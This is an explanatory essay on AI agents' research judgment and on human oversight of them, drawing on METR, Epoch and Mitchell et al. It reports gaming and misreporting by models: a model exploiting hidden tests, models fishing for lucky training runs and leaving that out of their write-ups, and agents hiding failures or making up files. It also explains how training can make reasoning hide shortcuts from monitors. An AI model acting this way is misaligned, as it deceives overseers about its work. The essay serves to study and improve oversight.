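People also struggle to anticipate what to forbid. While testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, which few people would think to prohibit by name. METR believes that prompt wording can affect how often models cheat, which fits Kouremetis's finding that a stricter prompt cut cheating on hacking tasks by about three quarters. Clear limits are therefore worth writing down, but a limit that protects something irreplaceable should also be built into the harness.

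### Judging work that no program can check

Training with automatic checks has improved models most in coding and mathematics. In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work where success is harder to define. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

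Models are improving at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar," and it now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar." Apparently a design can be borderline above the bar and still not be one that METR's researchers would use. Faisal notes that the update includes only a few judgment tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

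Research projects test judgment over a longer period. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method that people recently developed in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced that method.

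On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods over similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a good score by luck. If a method has no effect and its scores are normally distributed around the baseline, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.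 Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the research carefully, which reduces the benefit of delegating it.

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for both projects without help, but the original researchers rejected the agents' papers. The researchers graded the papers as they would for a leading AI conference and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or made up, and had presented negative results as substantial findings. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, nearly all the same problems appeared.

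Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Anonymous reviewing would avoid some of this bias, but it is unreliable in other ways. NeurIPS, the conference where the original researchers submitted their papers, has twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. The graders here were confident, though, and the scores were not close to acceptance.

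Models do better on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 percent on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Using the models for these tasks could save a lot of time, but a person still has to find what is missing or wrong.

Checking becomes more important as agents produce more work. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 research papers and 50 of them are good. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the good papers and 10 percent of the bad ones will accept 45 good papers and 95 bad ones, so about a third of the accepted papers are good. If persuasive write-ups lead the reviewer to accept 20 percent of the bad papers, the share falls to about a fifth. Having the agent write another 1,000 papers wouldn't improve either share.

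### Correcting course

Kirgis and colleagues' agents had plenty of warning that their research was going badly. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including copies of the model, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later raised. But the agents added caveats to their findings and continued with the same unpromising approach. They had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.

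This suggests that an agent may need less help finding faults than deciding what to do about them. A researcher who looked at the project on the second day could have told the agent to drop its dataset and start again. That would have taken a few minutes, but the researcher would have needed to know the subject well.

Telling agents to start over more readily wouldn't solve the problem, because they also give up on good ideas. Epoch gave its task to two newer models that showed signs of having memorized the human method. Fable 5.1 began to implement it, got several bad results and abandoned it. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with a partial version but still fell short of the original. When an experiment fails, an agent has to work out whether the idea is wrong or it made a mistake carrying it out. If the website agent's copied site couldn't reach its database, for example, the new host might be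 unsuitable or the password might have a typo.

### How human direction limits the pace of work

The work that people still lead limits how much faster a project can go. If people do a share $h$ of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest instantly, the maximum speedup is

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{h}$$

If AI took over a quarter of the work, for example, $h$ would be 0.75 and the project would go at most 1.33 times as fast. If people had to do only 10 percent of the work, it would go at most 10 times as fast.

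METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of that acceleration. By the formula, AI could double the pace only by taking over at least half of the work or by also speeding up the work that people lead, for example by writing their code. The comparison is rough, because progress in capabilities isn't proportional to the amount of work done.

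METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is hard to reconcile with the poor results on judgment tasks, unless people can supply the missing judgment fast enough to keep up. Outsiders can't examine much of the basis for METR's conclusions because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Separately, METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

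Figures like these measure how fast the work goes, not how well people supervise it. A project can also speed up because people check less of the work.

### Approving risky actions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. This could weaken even approval, which seems the easiest part of human direction to keep because a person only has to say yes or no.

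Some of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues present is about attention. People who supervise an agent have to think about their own task, follow the agent's plan and foresee what each action could do, while the agent produces text faster than they can read it. As approval requests pile up, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong, especially if they see it before forming their own view. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced software developers often assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

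Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people will lose skills. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice anomalies. Beginners who rely on agents may never learn the work well enough to check it. A team that has let an agent handle its last five website moves might not recognize a bad DNS record in the sixth.

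Careless approval could also affect future models. If developers train on approvals as signs of good work, they will reward whatever gets tired people to click "approve," such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next model would then be harder to supervise properly, even if nobody intended this.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the organization that uses it. Here is how some of them might apply to the website move:

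| Proposal | Example |
|---|---|
| Have people record their own view before they see the agent's | The team writes down when it would switch the DNS records, then reads the agent's recommendation |
| Group related actions for review | The agent presents all its DNS changes together and doesn't ask about each one |
| Use programs for checks that need no judgment | A program compares the two databases before anyone considers deleting the old one |
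| Plant known errors | The agent's report sometimes includes a deliberate mistake, and a reviewer who misses it takes a break |
| Practice without AI | Someone on the team occasionally moves a small site by hand |
| Separate the roles | The person who approves the deletion isn't the one who gets credit for meeting the deadline |

Planted errors would help estimate the chance that a reviewer catches a serious mistake, which people otherwise have to guess. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the chance of catching similar errors is probably between 50 and 85 percent. Real mistakes may be harder to spot, though. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to rate staff.

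The evidence is stronger for inattention than for loss of skill. Much of the research on skill concerns people who used AI to do a task for them, not people who supervised an agent. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they may have just put in less effort. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore a plausible prediction about people who supervise agents, but it is not yet established.

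People might also learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than authorizing one step of a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. This is a good reason to expect supervision to remain difficult, but people could still improve with practice and better tools. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for better tools, but they worry that explanations can be wrong or create unjustified trust, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work.

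Another objection is that more reliable agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown that training can make oversight unnecessary, and that laws and safety frameworks require it now. They also doubt that an agent could ever be perfect, since people have conflicting needs. But an agent doesn't have to be perfect for a company to require fewer approvals. If serious mistakes become rare enough, a reviewer may catch more of them by checking three important decisions a day than three hundred trivial ones. This fits their proposal to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgment.

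Most of these measures slow work down, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them from relying too much on AI. Companies that compete on speed will be tempted to drop the measures. It is also unclear how well they would work together with today's agents. Mitchell and colleagues drew most of them from research on other kinds of automation and call for more testing.

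### When the plan leaves something out

Even an alert reviewer can judge only what the agent shows. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents hid failures by reporting unsupported results or making up files.

Training could make this worse. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking shortcuts, but penalizes it only when its written reasoning mentions one. Before training, the model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks and mentions 90. Afterward, it still takes 100 but mentions only 60. Anyone who read only the reasoning would think the model had cut its shortcuts by a third, when the number of hidden shortcuts had risen from 10 to 40.

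This can happen without the model intending to hide anything, because training makes penalized text less likely. Models can also do some planning in their activations without writing it down, so a model can sometimes take a shortcut without explaining it in writing.

Such a penalty could destroy the kind of evidence that Epoch's experiment produced. The transcripts showed that Sol and Fable 5 had both recognized that their repeated runs would falsely inflate their scores, but neither model made this clear in its write-up.

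Approving a plan is therefore not enough when an action could do serious damage. The team can approve the exact command instead, and the harness can block anything else. A program can test that the backup restores correctly before the agent deletes the old host. Afterward, someone can compare the agent's account of the job with the log of what it ran, a check that Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. These precautions work even if the agent's reasoning is incomplete, but they wouldn't reveal that the old host also sends the company's invoices. The log shows only what the agent did, so someone who knows the business would have to think of the invoices.
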